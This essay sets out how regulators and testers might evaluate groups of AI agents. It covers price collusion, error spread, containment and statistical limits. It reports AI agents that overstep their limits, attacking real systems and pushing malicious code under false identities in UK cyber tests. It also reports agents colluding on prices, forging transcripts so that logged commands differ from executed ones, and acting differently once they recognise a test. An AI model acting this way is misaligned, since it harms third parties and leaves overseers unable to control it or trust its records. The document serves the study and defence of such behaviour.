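Model thresholds have practical advantages over the alternatives. Only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and they do them only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). A regulator can keep track of that many runs but couldn't inspect every group of agents. Small firms can usually tell at once that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations doesn't apply to them.

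For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts gave an average of 0.68 to using training computation to pick out systems for further scrutiny. Respondents from the private sector averaged −0.17 on this, and everyone else 0.79. The experts agreed much more strongly, with an average of 1.20, that training computation alone shouldn't determine whether a risk is unacceptable. In a separate public consultation, 14 participants suggested thresholds based on context or reach and 11 suggested autonomy, but only one mentioned interactions between agents. Opinions may well have changed since large groups of agents became common, but choosing which systems to examine more closely is still different from judging whether they are safe.

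Training computation is therefore a sensible first filter for the largest developers, as long as other triggers can still apply to groups of agents that fall below the threshold. A company-size trigger would cover those developers' internal systems, and the number of agents and their permissions would determine which groups need outside testing. For everyone else, the law could require testing only when a group has both many agents and access to sensitive tools. That rule would cover the start-up but not the shop. Any threshold for the number of agents, such as 500, would be fairly arbitrary at first, so regulators should be able to revise it as they learn which groups cause trouble.

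### Who should carry the duty

Once a system is covered, somebody has to arrange and support the test. This could fall to the company that provides the model, the company that builds the system, the operator that runs it, or the platform where agents interact. Nugteren's plan leaves most of the testing to the companies that build and use a system, based on the broader principle that each party's responsibility should depend on what it can see.

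This works well for the 1,000 internal copies, because the developer fills every role. It also works for the start-up, which controls all 5,000 agents. The companies that trained the start-up's models can't see what happens after a download, so they could hardly test the agents as a group. They could still publish what they know about how the models behave together.

The hiring workflow is more difficult. The retailer can see all three agents, but it may have nobody who knows how to test them and no access to the models beyond an ordinary customer account. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) argues that if an employee uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications, the agent's provider takes on the high-risk duties. The provider has more expertise than the retailer but may know nothing about this use. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the duty arguably falls on the retailer, since a company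 that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can legally become its provider. If a software vendor designed the workflow, the vendor would be a better choice, because it understands the design and could spread the cost of a test over many customers. If the retailer built it, the retailer should carry the duty, and the three model providers should have to give the tester enough access to test the workflow.

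A rule that based responsibility only on what an operator can see would also let it reduce that responsibility by keeping fewer logs or not asking its suppliers questions. The law should instead base responsibility on what a party could reasonably find out and what it has the power to change. A duty to test would have to include a duty to act on what the operator learns, because visibility alone is not enough. OpenAI's staff, for example, knew in June that agents were using a message board.

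In the marketplace, the platform is the best candidate even though it sees only the traffic, because it can refuse entry to agents whose owners won't take part in a joint test. Each owner would still be responsible for supplying the agent it actually uses. Reid and colleagues' framework supports this division of responsibility. Where organisations share a set of rules, controls can come from both the deploying organisation and those rules. In open environments, they depend on the organisation and on voluntary collective action.

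On the open internet, where no platform can be responsible for testing, a law can still require each operator to test its own agent against imitation partners. No operator can fairly be held responsible for testing the whole group of agents, and a mandate covering such groups would require a test that nobody can carry out.

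## What a multi-agent test covers and how it is run

A platform that has to test the agents in its marketplace must first decide what to test for, because a test for price-fixing won't show whether the same agents could break into a bank. Six kinds of problem are worth considering for most groups of agents.

### What to test for

| Problem | Example | Something to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Agents together break into a system that one agent couldn't | Difference in success rate between the group and one agent with the same total computation |
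| Miscoordination | Two worker agents overwrite each other's changes | Share of jobs that fail although each agent can do its own part |
| Conflict | A buyer's agent and a seller's agent lose a deal that both owners wanted | Value lost compared with the best joint outcome |
| Collusion | Competing suppliers' agents keep prices high | Average price as a percentage above the competitive price |
| Spread of errors or hostile instructions | Every agent in a job adopts the wrong currency | Share of agents that act on a planted error or instruction |
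| Loss of human oversight | Staff approve hundreds of changes without reading them | Share of planted faults that staff catch at their normal workload |

A test of dangerous capability can easily overstate how much agents gain from working as a group. Ten agents use roughly ten times as much computation as one, so the fair comparison is with a single agent that gets the same total. But one very long run may use that computation poorly. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government institutes from several countries tested AI agents. On a hard set of hacking problems, one model used up its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, yet doubling the limit barely improved its results.

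The tester should therefore also give the single agent ten separate attempts. If it solves a problem 20% of the time, its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A group of ten that solves the problem 85% of the time would look more than four times as capable as one agent given a single attempt, but it would do slightly worse than ten agents that never communicated. Repeated attempts mattered in the joint exercise, where one model solved 45 of 79 easier problems in some attempts but not in others.

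To tell miscoordination from ordinary error, a tester can rerun each agent's part of the job with correct input. If every agent then succeeds, the fault probably lies in what they passed to one another. Reid and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that asks a booking agent for a flight without naming the departure city. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. They also cite a study that attributed about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to such problems.

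Conflict is harder to measure because the tester has to know what a good outcome would have been. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) solves this with 1,535 high-stakes scenarios in which researchers can identify the best outcome for everyone involved. Frontier models reached it in only 61% of cases. They also behaved more selfishly when the researchers described the same kind of situation in formal game-theory terms, so a tester should phrase each conflict in several ways. When agents share a limited resource, the tester can more simply measure how long it lasts. Reid and colleagues describe simulations in which language models harvested a renewable resource, such as fish, and usually exhausted it quickly even though a sustainable strategy was available.

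To test how errors spread, testers can corrupt one agent's output, delay its replies or make it unavailable, and then see whether the group contains the fault, recovers from it or makes it worse. They should keep the group running for a while afterwards, because an error can become harder to remove once agents have acted on it. In 2025, an agent in the AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies share a digital workspace, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, although humans repeatedly told them there was no list. This was one uncontrolled episode with models that are now old, but because the agents ran on different models, it suggests that mixing models won't by itself stop an error from spreading.

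Hostile instructions can spread in the same way. A useful measure is the average number of other agents each affected agent passes them to. If it stays above one, the instructions will reach more and more of the group. Confidential information can spread too. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models summarising meetings between several parties leaked private information about 40% of the time, even when explicitly told to protect it. Models also get worse at withholding information as a conversation grows longer, so a short test will probably understate the risk.

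A test of human oversight has to include the human reviewers. Suppose a tester plants 20 faults among the changes that the shop's staff review. If the staff catch 18 when they have plenty of time but only nine on an ordinary day, workload accounts for the difference. Reid and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a finished job, and measuring their accuracy and speed. Finally, a tester can shut down the orchestrator and count how many worker agents are still running a minute later.

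### Testing a marketplace for price collusion

Suppose the operator of the hardware marketplace hires an outside tester to find out whether suppliers' sales agents will push up the prices that purchasing agents pay. All figures for this marketplace are invented.

The tester starts by writing down a claim that the results could disprove. For example, the claim might be that when four sales agents compete to sell the same server for 500 daily rounds, the average price over the last 100 rounds stays within 5% of the competitive price. "The agents don't collude" would be too vague, because it doesn't specify which agents, how long they interact or what counts as collusion. The number of rounds matters because prices can take a long time to settle. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two pricing agents reached a stable price in all ten runs, but took 195 rounds on average. A tester who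 stopped after 50 rounds would probably not have seen where prices ended up.

Next, the tester chooses the agents, their roles and the links between them. Each supplier provides the sales agent it uses in practice, with the same model, instructions, tools and memory, and the tester records the version. Purchasing agents can request quotes and place orders. Sales agents can see one another's published prices, as they can in the real marketplace. In some runs, they can also exchange messages.

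Each sales agent then needs rivals to compete with, and there are four main options:

- Copies of the same agent are cheap and easy to get. Since collusion tends to be weaker among agents that differ, as *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) also notes, good results with copies are fairly reassuring, but bad ones may exaggerate the problem.
- Other suppliers' agents are the most realistic, if the suppliers will provide them.
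- Scripted sellers follow fixed rules, such as always matching the lowest price. They make results easy to repeat but can't develop a strategy of their own.
- Hostile agents try to recruit the others into a cartel or plant instructions in their messages. They belong in any test of an open marketplace. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions on Moltbook, the social network for agents.

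The tester also has to build an environment, in this case a copy of the marketplace with simulated orders and a fixed rule for how demand falls as prices rise. The rule lets the tester calculate two reference prices. Fully competitive suppliers would charge $1,000 for a server, and suppliers acting as a single monopolist would charge $1,300. Nobody knows these prices exactly in a real market, so being able to calculate them is a big advantage of simulation. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* used the same approach in its pricing experiments, with a competitive price of about $1.47 and a monopoly price of about $1.92. The two agents settled at about $1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price and nearly three quarters of the way to the monopoly price.

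A crude test environment can distort the results. Some of the simulated tools in the joint exercise didn't accept commands that the real versions accept, so agents failed for reasons unrelated to safety. Agents sometimes showed signs of recognising that they were in a simulation. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents and a narrow range of actions, then adding more of both as the tester comes to understand the group.

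The sales agents can change prices and send messages inside the sandbox, but can do nothing outside it. The tester logs every price, message, tool call and shared-file change under a separate identity for each running agent, because copies would otherwise be hard to tell apart. The tester also keeps the agents' written reasoning. Nobody should later use the monitoring results to train the agents, because Reid and colleagues warn that this could encourage the agents to evade monitoring.

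The tester is now ready to run the group, along with simpler set-ups that serve as baselines:

| Set-up | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier's agent against three scripted sellers that always charge $1,000 | $1,010 for the agent's own servers | 1% |
| Four copies of the agent that can't see one another's prices or exchange messages | $1,020 | 2% |
| Four copies that can see prices but can't exchange messages | $1,080 | 8% |
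| Four copies that can see prices and exchange messages | $1,170 | 17% |
| Four suppliers' own agents, on different models, that can see prices and exchange messages | $1,060 | 6% |

The agent would have passed easily if the tester had used only the single-agent baseline. Nearly half the increase appears among copies that can see prices but can't exchange messages, so a marketplace that banned messages between sellers would solve only part of the problem. If the tester had run only the group with messages, it might have attributed the whole increase to them. The group that most resembles the real market narrowly fails to meet the 5% limit.

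A high average price could mean that agents are colluding or that they are bad at setting prices. Testers can investigate by calculating each agent's regret, the extra profit it could have made with the best price in hindsight. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) discusses this measure for agents that bid in auctions. A seller that keeps passing up profitable price cuts has high regret, but this too could result from either collusion or incompetence.

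*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* also tests whether agents enforce high prices, since a cartel usually needs some way to punish a member that undercuts the others. In separate runs, the marketplace's tester could force one seller to cut its price for a single round. An ordinary competitor might respond by cutting its own price, but if the other three sellers charged unprofitably low prices for 12 rounds and then all returned to $1,170, that would look much more like enforcement.

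The tester should score individual agents as well as the group. One sales agent might send most of the messages about keeping prices "stable" while all four earn extra profit, so the messages alone wouldn't show who benefits. In the real pricing experiments, agents' written reasoning often mentioned stability and avoiding price wars. Such reasoning is useful evidence, but its absence proves little. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* cites research in which monitoring the agents' reasoning failed to reveal collusion.

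Last, the tester reports what it left untested. The marketplace test covered four sellers, one product and one rule for demand. It didn't include sellers with unequal costs, agents that join halfway through, or messages outside the marketplace. Even a modest extension would take many runs. If each seller can use any of five models, there are 70 combinations. Running each combination 20 times would take 1,400 runs, and repeating them under three different rules for messages would take 4,200. A tester will have to choose a small share of these, and readers of the report need to know which ones.

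### Official methods and research test suites

Few of the methods that governments and researchers have published cover this whole procedure, and some of those described as tests of agents involve only single agents. Seah and colleagues' joint exercise, for example, tested single agents with tools. It brought together institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The participants aimed to improve testing methods rather than to rank models, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

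One half of the exercise dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two unnamed models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Two other models judged the results, and human annotators assessed them separately. The better model passed about 46% of tasks on average and the other about 23%. A failure didn't always mean that an agent had done something harmful, because refusing a harmless task and some technical errors also counted as failures. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

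The most useful lesson for group tests is that the model judges often disagreed with the human annotators. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient. In one case, a judge recorded that an agent had started a harmful task but still labelled the result an outright refusal. The records of a group are longer and more tangled than those of one agent, so model judges may well do worse on them. Testers should prefer outcomes that a program can check, such as prices, and have people read a sample of the rest.

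One type of task in the exercise came close to a multi-agent test. While doing something harmless, such as reading a file, an agent found planted instructions to send away private data or money. Another company's agent could plant similar instructions, but it could also improve them and try again.

In the cybersecurity half, the institutes ran two open models on sets of 40 and 79 hacking problems, with ten attempts at each problem. The choice of problem set affected success rates more than anything else they varied. Changing the agents' prompts or removing one tool made no significant difference. Those changes may matter more in groups of agents, where prompts assign the roles and a missing tool can force one agent to depend on another.

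The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* objects to the common practice of testing groups of language models with classic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. The results are easy to score, but such games are much simpler than real situations and probably appear in the models' training data. Small changes in wording can also change how a model plays, and it may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

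The Foundation would instead measure properties of individual agents that help to predict how they will interact. It groups these properties into five clusters:

- basic motivations, such as altruism, spite and how much the agent values future rewards
- how well the agent models itself and others, including whom it can trust
- communication and commitments, including deception, threats and keeping promises
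- how the agent understands and follows social norms, and whether it helps to enforce them
- strategic behaviour, such as pursuing goals consistently and resisting exploitation

Many of these properties can be either capabilities or propensities, and having them isn't always good. For example, an agent that keeps its promises is a good trading partner but would also be a reliable member of a cartel.

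The pricing experiments show how this could work. They used "patient" agents with a discount factor of 0.95, meaning that a dollar of profit in the next round was worth 95 cents now. A patient seller has more reason to give up a quick gain from undercutting its rivals to keep prices high later. A tester could measure how patient each supplier's agent is, predict which groups will raise prices, and then run a few of those groups in simulation to check. The Foundation recommends using simulations to check predictions rather than as the basis of the evaluation.

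That would save a lot of runs, and it fits Yu and colleagues' success in using tests of individual agents to predict how errors spread. But somebody has to know which properties matter. The Foundation acknowledged that an important property might be missing or badly defined, and that an agent may show a property in one group but not in another. It also argued that language models at the time were not very strategic, so cooperation in a test might only reflect incompetence. This is probably less of a worry now for the strongest models, since the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face divided up work for days without anyone asking them to.

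Recent research suites tend to cover one kind of interaction each. *DPBench* (2026) tests coordination when several agents need the same resource at once, and *CLASHarness* (2026) tests conflict between agents that operate computers. *Colosseum* tests groups of agents for collusion and includes secret channels. A regulator could combine several of these suites to cover most of the problems in the table above. It would still have to adapt them to each operator's agents and connections, because a standard suite tests the ones it comes with.

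The framework by Reid and colleagues is more useful for planning such a test. It sorts groups of agents by who governs them and matches each kind of group to a form of testing: sandbox tests of the whole group, joint tests under shared rules, or tests with imitation partners, which may be copies of the organisation's own agent. The framework reports no test results of its own.

Reid and colleagues also suggest checking whether agents behave well only because someone is watching. The tester repeats the same situation and changes one statement in the instructions, telling agents in the first run that they are being evaluated and in the second that nobody is monitoring them. If the marketplace's prices were 6% too high in the first run and 15% too high in the second, the lower figure would be a poor guide to real trading. Reid and colleagues still describe a wide gap between the simplified simulations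 that testers use today and what happens once a group of agents is in service. They offer their controls as options for organisations to choose from, so a legislature couldn't simply copy the framework into law as a standard test.

### Keeping the test contained

The pricing test needs no connection to the outside world, but a test of hacking ability gives capable agents tools for attack and a reason to use them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran one cybersecurity evaluation 122 times on seven frontier models. It gave the agents live internet access, as a real attacker would have, and switched off the safeguards that normally block misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. Anthropic's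 Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, the last day of the runs, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI's investigation found limited real-world effects, but the most serious attempts failed.

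AISI meant to test the agents separately, but one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with account details. Agents in later runs found the details and used them. The evaluation had become a small multi-agent system that nobody designed. Its runs were also no longer fully independent, which makes their results harder to interpret.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* lists several causes AISI identified for the agents' behavior. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people. AISI hadn't designed its monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran. The agents were also more persistent than AISI expected, and the nearly impossible tasks may have pushed them towards more unusual methods. OpenAI's agents also had impossible tasks in July. Testers could reduce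 this pressure by including fewer such tasks and giving agents a way to give up. One model in the joint exercise had a tool for giving up and often used it long before it reached its token limit.

A sandbox can fail even when the tester intends to keep agents offline. In July, Anthropic disclosed that a review of 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations had found three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. The cause was a misconfigured environment supplied by Irregular, a private testing firm, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026).

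Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, whereas AISI had incidents in ten of its 122 runs. The difference is little evidence about the models, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. It does suggest that isolation prevents most incidents, although one wrong setting can break that isolation. OpenAI reported the same kind of failure when Irregular tested its models, so one supplier's mistake affected two developers. A law that sends many companies to a few approved testers should also require regular checks of the testers' sandboxes.

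Telling agents that they are in a sandbox is not a safeguard. Anthropic's prompt said they had no internet access, but the models found signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet, then went back to treating the exercise as a simulation. Only the third model, an internal research prototype, concluded that the target was real and stopped, though Anthropic thought it had already gone too far.

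AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened control of internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations, and that it could resume most of its work. Testers now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and design each test assuming that a capable model may try to go beyond its task.

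In a group test, the tester should also work out what the agents could do with their combined permissions. It should give them only fake passwords, and clear every shared service between runs so that nothing passes from one group to the next. It also needs to be able to stop the whole group at once, since stopping one agent may leave others to continue its work.

These precautions make some tests less realistic. Agents that can reach only an imitation of the internet can't use everything a real attacker could, so the tester may underestimate them. That loss of realism is acceptable in a compulsory test of hacking ability, because the alternative is to let hundreds of capable agents practise near real systems. A pricing test is almost as realistic offline, and a regulator could require one well before it trusts anyone to run a hacking test.

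## How far the results can be trusted

The marketplace's tester had 70 possible groups because each of four sellers could use any of five models. With ten models, interchangeable places and repeats allowed, the number of groups is:

C(10 + 4 − 1, 4) = C(13, 4) = 715

If the tester also tried five communication layouts, such as a hub or a swarm, in 20 scenarios, and ran each case 100 times because outcomes vary, the 715 groups would require 7.15 million runs (715 × 5 × 20 × 100). At $5 a run, that would cost about $36 million. An eleventh model would add 286 groups and another 2.86 million runs, so the tester would probably never catch up with new releases.

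### Choosing which groups to run

The simplest way to test fewer groups is to pick them at random. Fifty random groups give a fair estimate of the average failure rate across all 715, but an average can hide a few very bad groups. If seven of the 715 were dangerous, a random sample of 50 would miss all seven about 60% of the time. The tester could favour the groups most common in the real marketplace, which would make the average more relevant but unusual groups even less likely to be tested.

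A tester can instead search for the worst case by changing the partners, messages and layout in whatever way makes the agents behave worse. This finds dangerous groups much faster, but it doesn't show how often they would arise in practice. People can also easily exaggerate how much testing a search involves. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the last answer, has run one trial rather than a hundred.

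A search that finds nothing can be strong evidence that a system is acceptable if the tester knows how accurate the search is. Suppose a method finds a problem in 90% of unsafe systems and in 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. To measure the 90%, the tester needs a system with a known flaw, such as a group that includes an agent planted to collude. Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, writes that AI laboratories routinely build such reference systems but almost never report how often their methods catch the flaw.

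The tester could also reduce the number of groups by sorting possible partners into five classes (cooperative, competitive, careless, exploitative and hostile) and choosing one agent to represent each. A supplier's agent with three partners then has only 35 possible groups. But this relies on agents in the same class behaving alike, which a test with one agent per class can't check. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) makes the equivalent point that if a benchmark uses only one source per category, no method can estimate how much sources within a category differ. With three agents per class there are 680 possible groups, nearly as many as at the start, although the tester could sample from them.

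A sensible plan would test random groups of agents to estimate how often failures occur, and use a worst-case search to look for failures the sample missed. The tester should report the two sets of results separately, because a failure rate calculated from both would not measure how often failures occur.

### Rare failures

After n independent runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that a group's failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For example, 300 clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. The rule follows because a group that fails in a share p of runs has a (1 − p)^n chance of n clean runs in a row, which is 5% when p ≈ 3/n.

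The table uses Kaur's figures for the number of clean runs needed. The last column assumes a company that runs 10,000 jobs a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Independent clean runs needed | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1 |

Even the plan with 7.15 million runs would give each combination of group, layout and scenario only 100 runs. If all 100 had no failures, that combination could still fail about 3% of the time.

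Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough to detect common kinds of harm but far too small to detect rare, catastrophic ones. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, contains 520 harmful requests. A system that causes harm in 0.1% of cases would complete it without a failure 59% of the time. The harm rates in these calculations are assumptions because developers publish few real ones.

Testers can partly get around the rarity of a harmful event by counting a more common event that tends to come before it. OpenAI's agents left notes for one another two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so a test that counted such notes would have needed far fewer runs than one that counted break-ins. But the tester would need evidence that fewer notes mean fewer break-ins, because a developer could train its agents to stop leaving notes without making them less likely to attack.

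### Many agents but few observations

A run with 1,200 agents may look like 1,200 observations, but agents that read one another's messages tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of agents in a run and r is the correlation between their outcomes. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the number of independent observations they are worth. If r is 0.1, then 1,200 agents are worth:

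1,200 / (1 + 1,199 × 0.1) = 1,200 / 120.9 ≈ 10

Adding agents to the same run hardly helps, because the run can never be worth more than 1/r independent observations, which is 10 here. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same limit for people's ratings of AI output. Splitting the same agents into ten separate groups of 120 would give about 93 independent observations. The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the true correlation could easily be higher when agents recruit one another, as they did in July.

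If none of the 1,200 agents misbehaved, but they amount to only ten independent observations, the failure rate could still be as high as about 26%. A careless tester who applied the rule of three to all 1,200 agents would report a rate below 0.25%. Kaur warns that using an adjusted sample size is only a rough approximation, but the 26% limit is much closer to the truth than 0.25%.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested whether copies of the same model change when they talk to each other. They put eight copies in each group and gave each copy one of two private briefs about how to divide a budget. Some groups talked for 30 rounds and others didn't talk at all. Every copy answered a short personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, before and after this stage. Added up over five traits, the answers of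 copies that had talked shifted by about 0.9 points more than the answers of copies that hadn't. The result was almost the same for two different budget problems, and five other models showed average shifts in the same direction.

The researchers conclude that each group should count as one observation unless a comparison with agents that had no contact justifies treating its members as independent. That is good advice, but the experiment supports it less directly than the paper's title suggests. Agents that did a similar amount of writing alone also shifted, by about 0.7 points more than agents that had neither written nor had contact. The remaining 0.2-point difference was not statistically significant, so much of the change may come from a long working history rather than contact. The experiment also measured how far agents moved, not how closely their outcomes were correlated, so it doesn't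 provide a value for r.

Estimating r takes many separate runs. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* notes that the usual methods understate uncertainty when there are few clusters, and that pilot studies are usually too small to measure the correlation well. If the question is whether a group attacks anyone, each run is one observation whatever the value of r. Ruling out a 1% chance of an attack by a group of 1,200 would take about 300 runs without an attack, or 360,000 agents. The runs must also be kept separate. In AISI's runs, agents used account details that an earlier run had left behind.

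### Artificial partners and tests that agents recognise

More runs reduce random error but can't correct for a difference between the test and real use. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* in September 2026 that going from a model to a system to a group of agents introduces "a lot more sources of variance". A tester with enough money can reduce some of that variance by repeating runs and changing one thing at a time. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is also very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of a test.

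Suppose the marketplace's tester uses imitation sellers that never bluff. A thousand runs without a failure would put no upper limit on the failure rate with sellers that bluff. The test results can't show that the imitation sellers resemble the real ones in the ways that matter, so someone has to argue for that separately.

Kaur compared prompts from two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real users' questions and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real ones. But the real questions came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks. An equivalent study for groups of agents would compare messages in the sandbox with messages in the real marketplace.

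Agents may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of conversations and agents' work came from tests or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families, so today's strongest models may well do better.

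That experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when someone asks them, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. The evidence on behaviour is mixed:

- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers altered models' awareness of being tested. Safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model.
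- Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes more likely to misbehave when researchers suppressed its tendency to mention being tested, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026).
- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

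These findings don't necessarily conflict. A model may recognise a test without writing that down, so what it writes could be a poor guide to what influences it. Recognising a test also may not always make agents behave better. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment (a judgement on whether a model acts as its developer intends) because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, went further, writing in an open statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

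Test recognition is probably a bigger problem in groups of agents, although Li and colleagues tested models one at a time. If each of 50 agents independently had a 5% chance of recognising a test, the chance that at least one did would be about 92%, and that agent could then tell the others. The best check may be to compare test results with results from monitoring real use. If the shop's reviewing agent misses 1% of planted leaks in the sandbox but 6% in daily work, the sandbox result is too optimistic, whatever the reason.

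A valid result can also go out of date quickly. If four suppliers each change their agent about once a month, at different times, the group in the marketplace changes about once a week. Agents that keep a memory change even without an update, and the shifts that Zheng and colleagues measured took only 30 rounds. A fresh copy in a clean sandbox is much easier to test, but it is a poor stand-in for an agent that has been trading for months. Testers can reduce this problem by including agents with several weeks of simulated history.

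### Finding the cause of a failure

When a group of agents fails, its operator needs to know what to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected records of failed jobs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, three experts looked for the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. The accuracy figures Nugteren cites, 53.5% for finding the agent at fault and 14.2% for finding the step, come from AI methods tested on these records. The best of those methods found the right step in only 8.77% of cases for a more carefully designed system with five specialised agents.

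People found the task hard too. The experts spent about 84 hours on 184 cases, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The AI methods used older models such as GPT-4o and o1, but using a better model can't settle what should count as the cause.

If the orchestrator gets the currency wrong in the payment job and the reviewer misses it, correcting either agent would prevent the failure. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the failure is attributed to the orchestrator because its mistake came first, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps that rule. The shop might reasonably prefer to fix the reviewer, which could then catch other mistakes too. The newer method *CoLFA* (2026) separates the step where an error begins from later steps that pass it on, so an operator could see both.

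Some failures have no single decisive mistake. If four sales agents all keep prices high, correcting one of them may not lower the average price much. In such cases, *DCFA* (2026) chooses the step whose correction reduces the failure most, but this still blames one step when several contributed. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on groups of agents, notes that researchers could extend the usual formula to cover several agents, several steps or a whole chain of causes.

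A tester who can rerun the system doesn't have to rely on reading the record. *Dittany* (2026) describes an earlier method, DoVer, that corrects the suspected mistake and runs the job again. One success doesn't show that the correction worked, because results vary between runs. If the system fails half the time anyway, a correction that does nothing will appear to work in half of all reruns. Five successes in a row would happen by luck only about 3% of the time.

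Reruns can also test features of the set-up. In the invented marketplace test, letting copies exchange messages raised prices from 8% to 17% above the competitive level. Testers can establish this without deciding which agent was to blame. Such a finding is often more useful than naming an agent, because an operator can close a message channel more easily than it can change an agent's tendencies. A regulator should therefore be cautious about any rule that requires a tester to name a responsible agent.

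### When AI agents read the transcripts

The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens of ordinary English. METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed sub-agents. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigation used roughly $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free.

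METR's report is unusually open about errors in its own analysis. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When an agent in the incident used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, the analysis agent describing the act did not make clear that it was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying the act was, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

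The transcripts were not fully reliable. Some agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR's first search for deception missed this, but a later one found it in at least 96 transcripts, more than 7% of the total. All the examples METR found were small experiments that were easy to spot, and it saw no successful attempt to edit a transcript afterwards. But a good enough forgery might leave no trace in the transcript, so a tester should keep a second record, such as network logs, where the agents can't reach it.

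GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered some of the agents in the incident, so it was helping to investigate copies of itself. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but couldn't rule them out. An unrelated model would be a safer reader, although adding more AI readers may help less than expected. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families were worth only about two independent judges when classifying short texts, because they made such similar mistakes. Asking the same model again helps even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by one model were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings.

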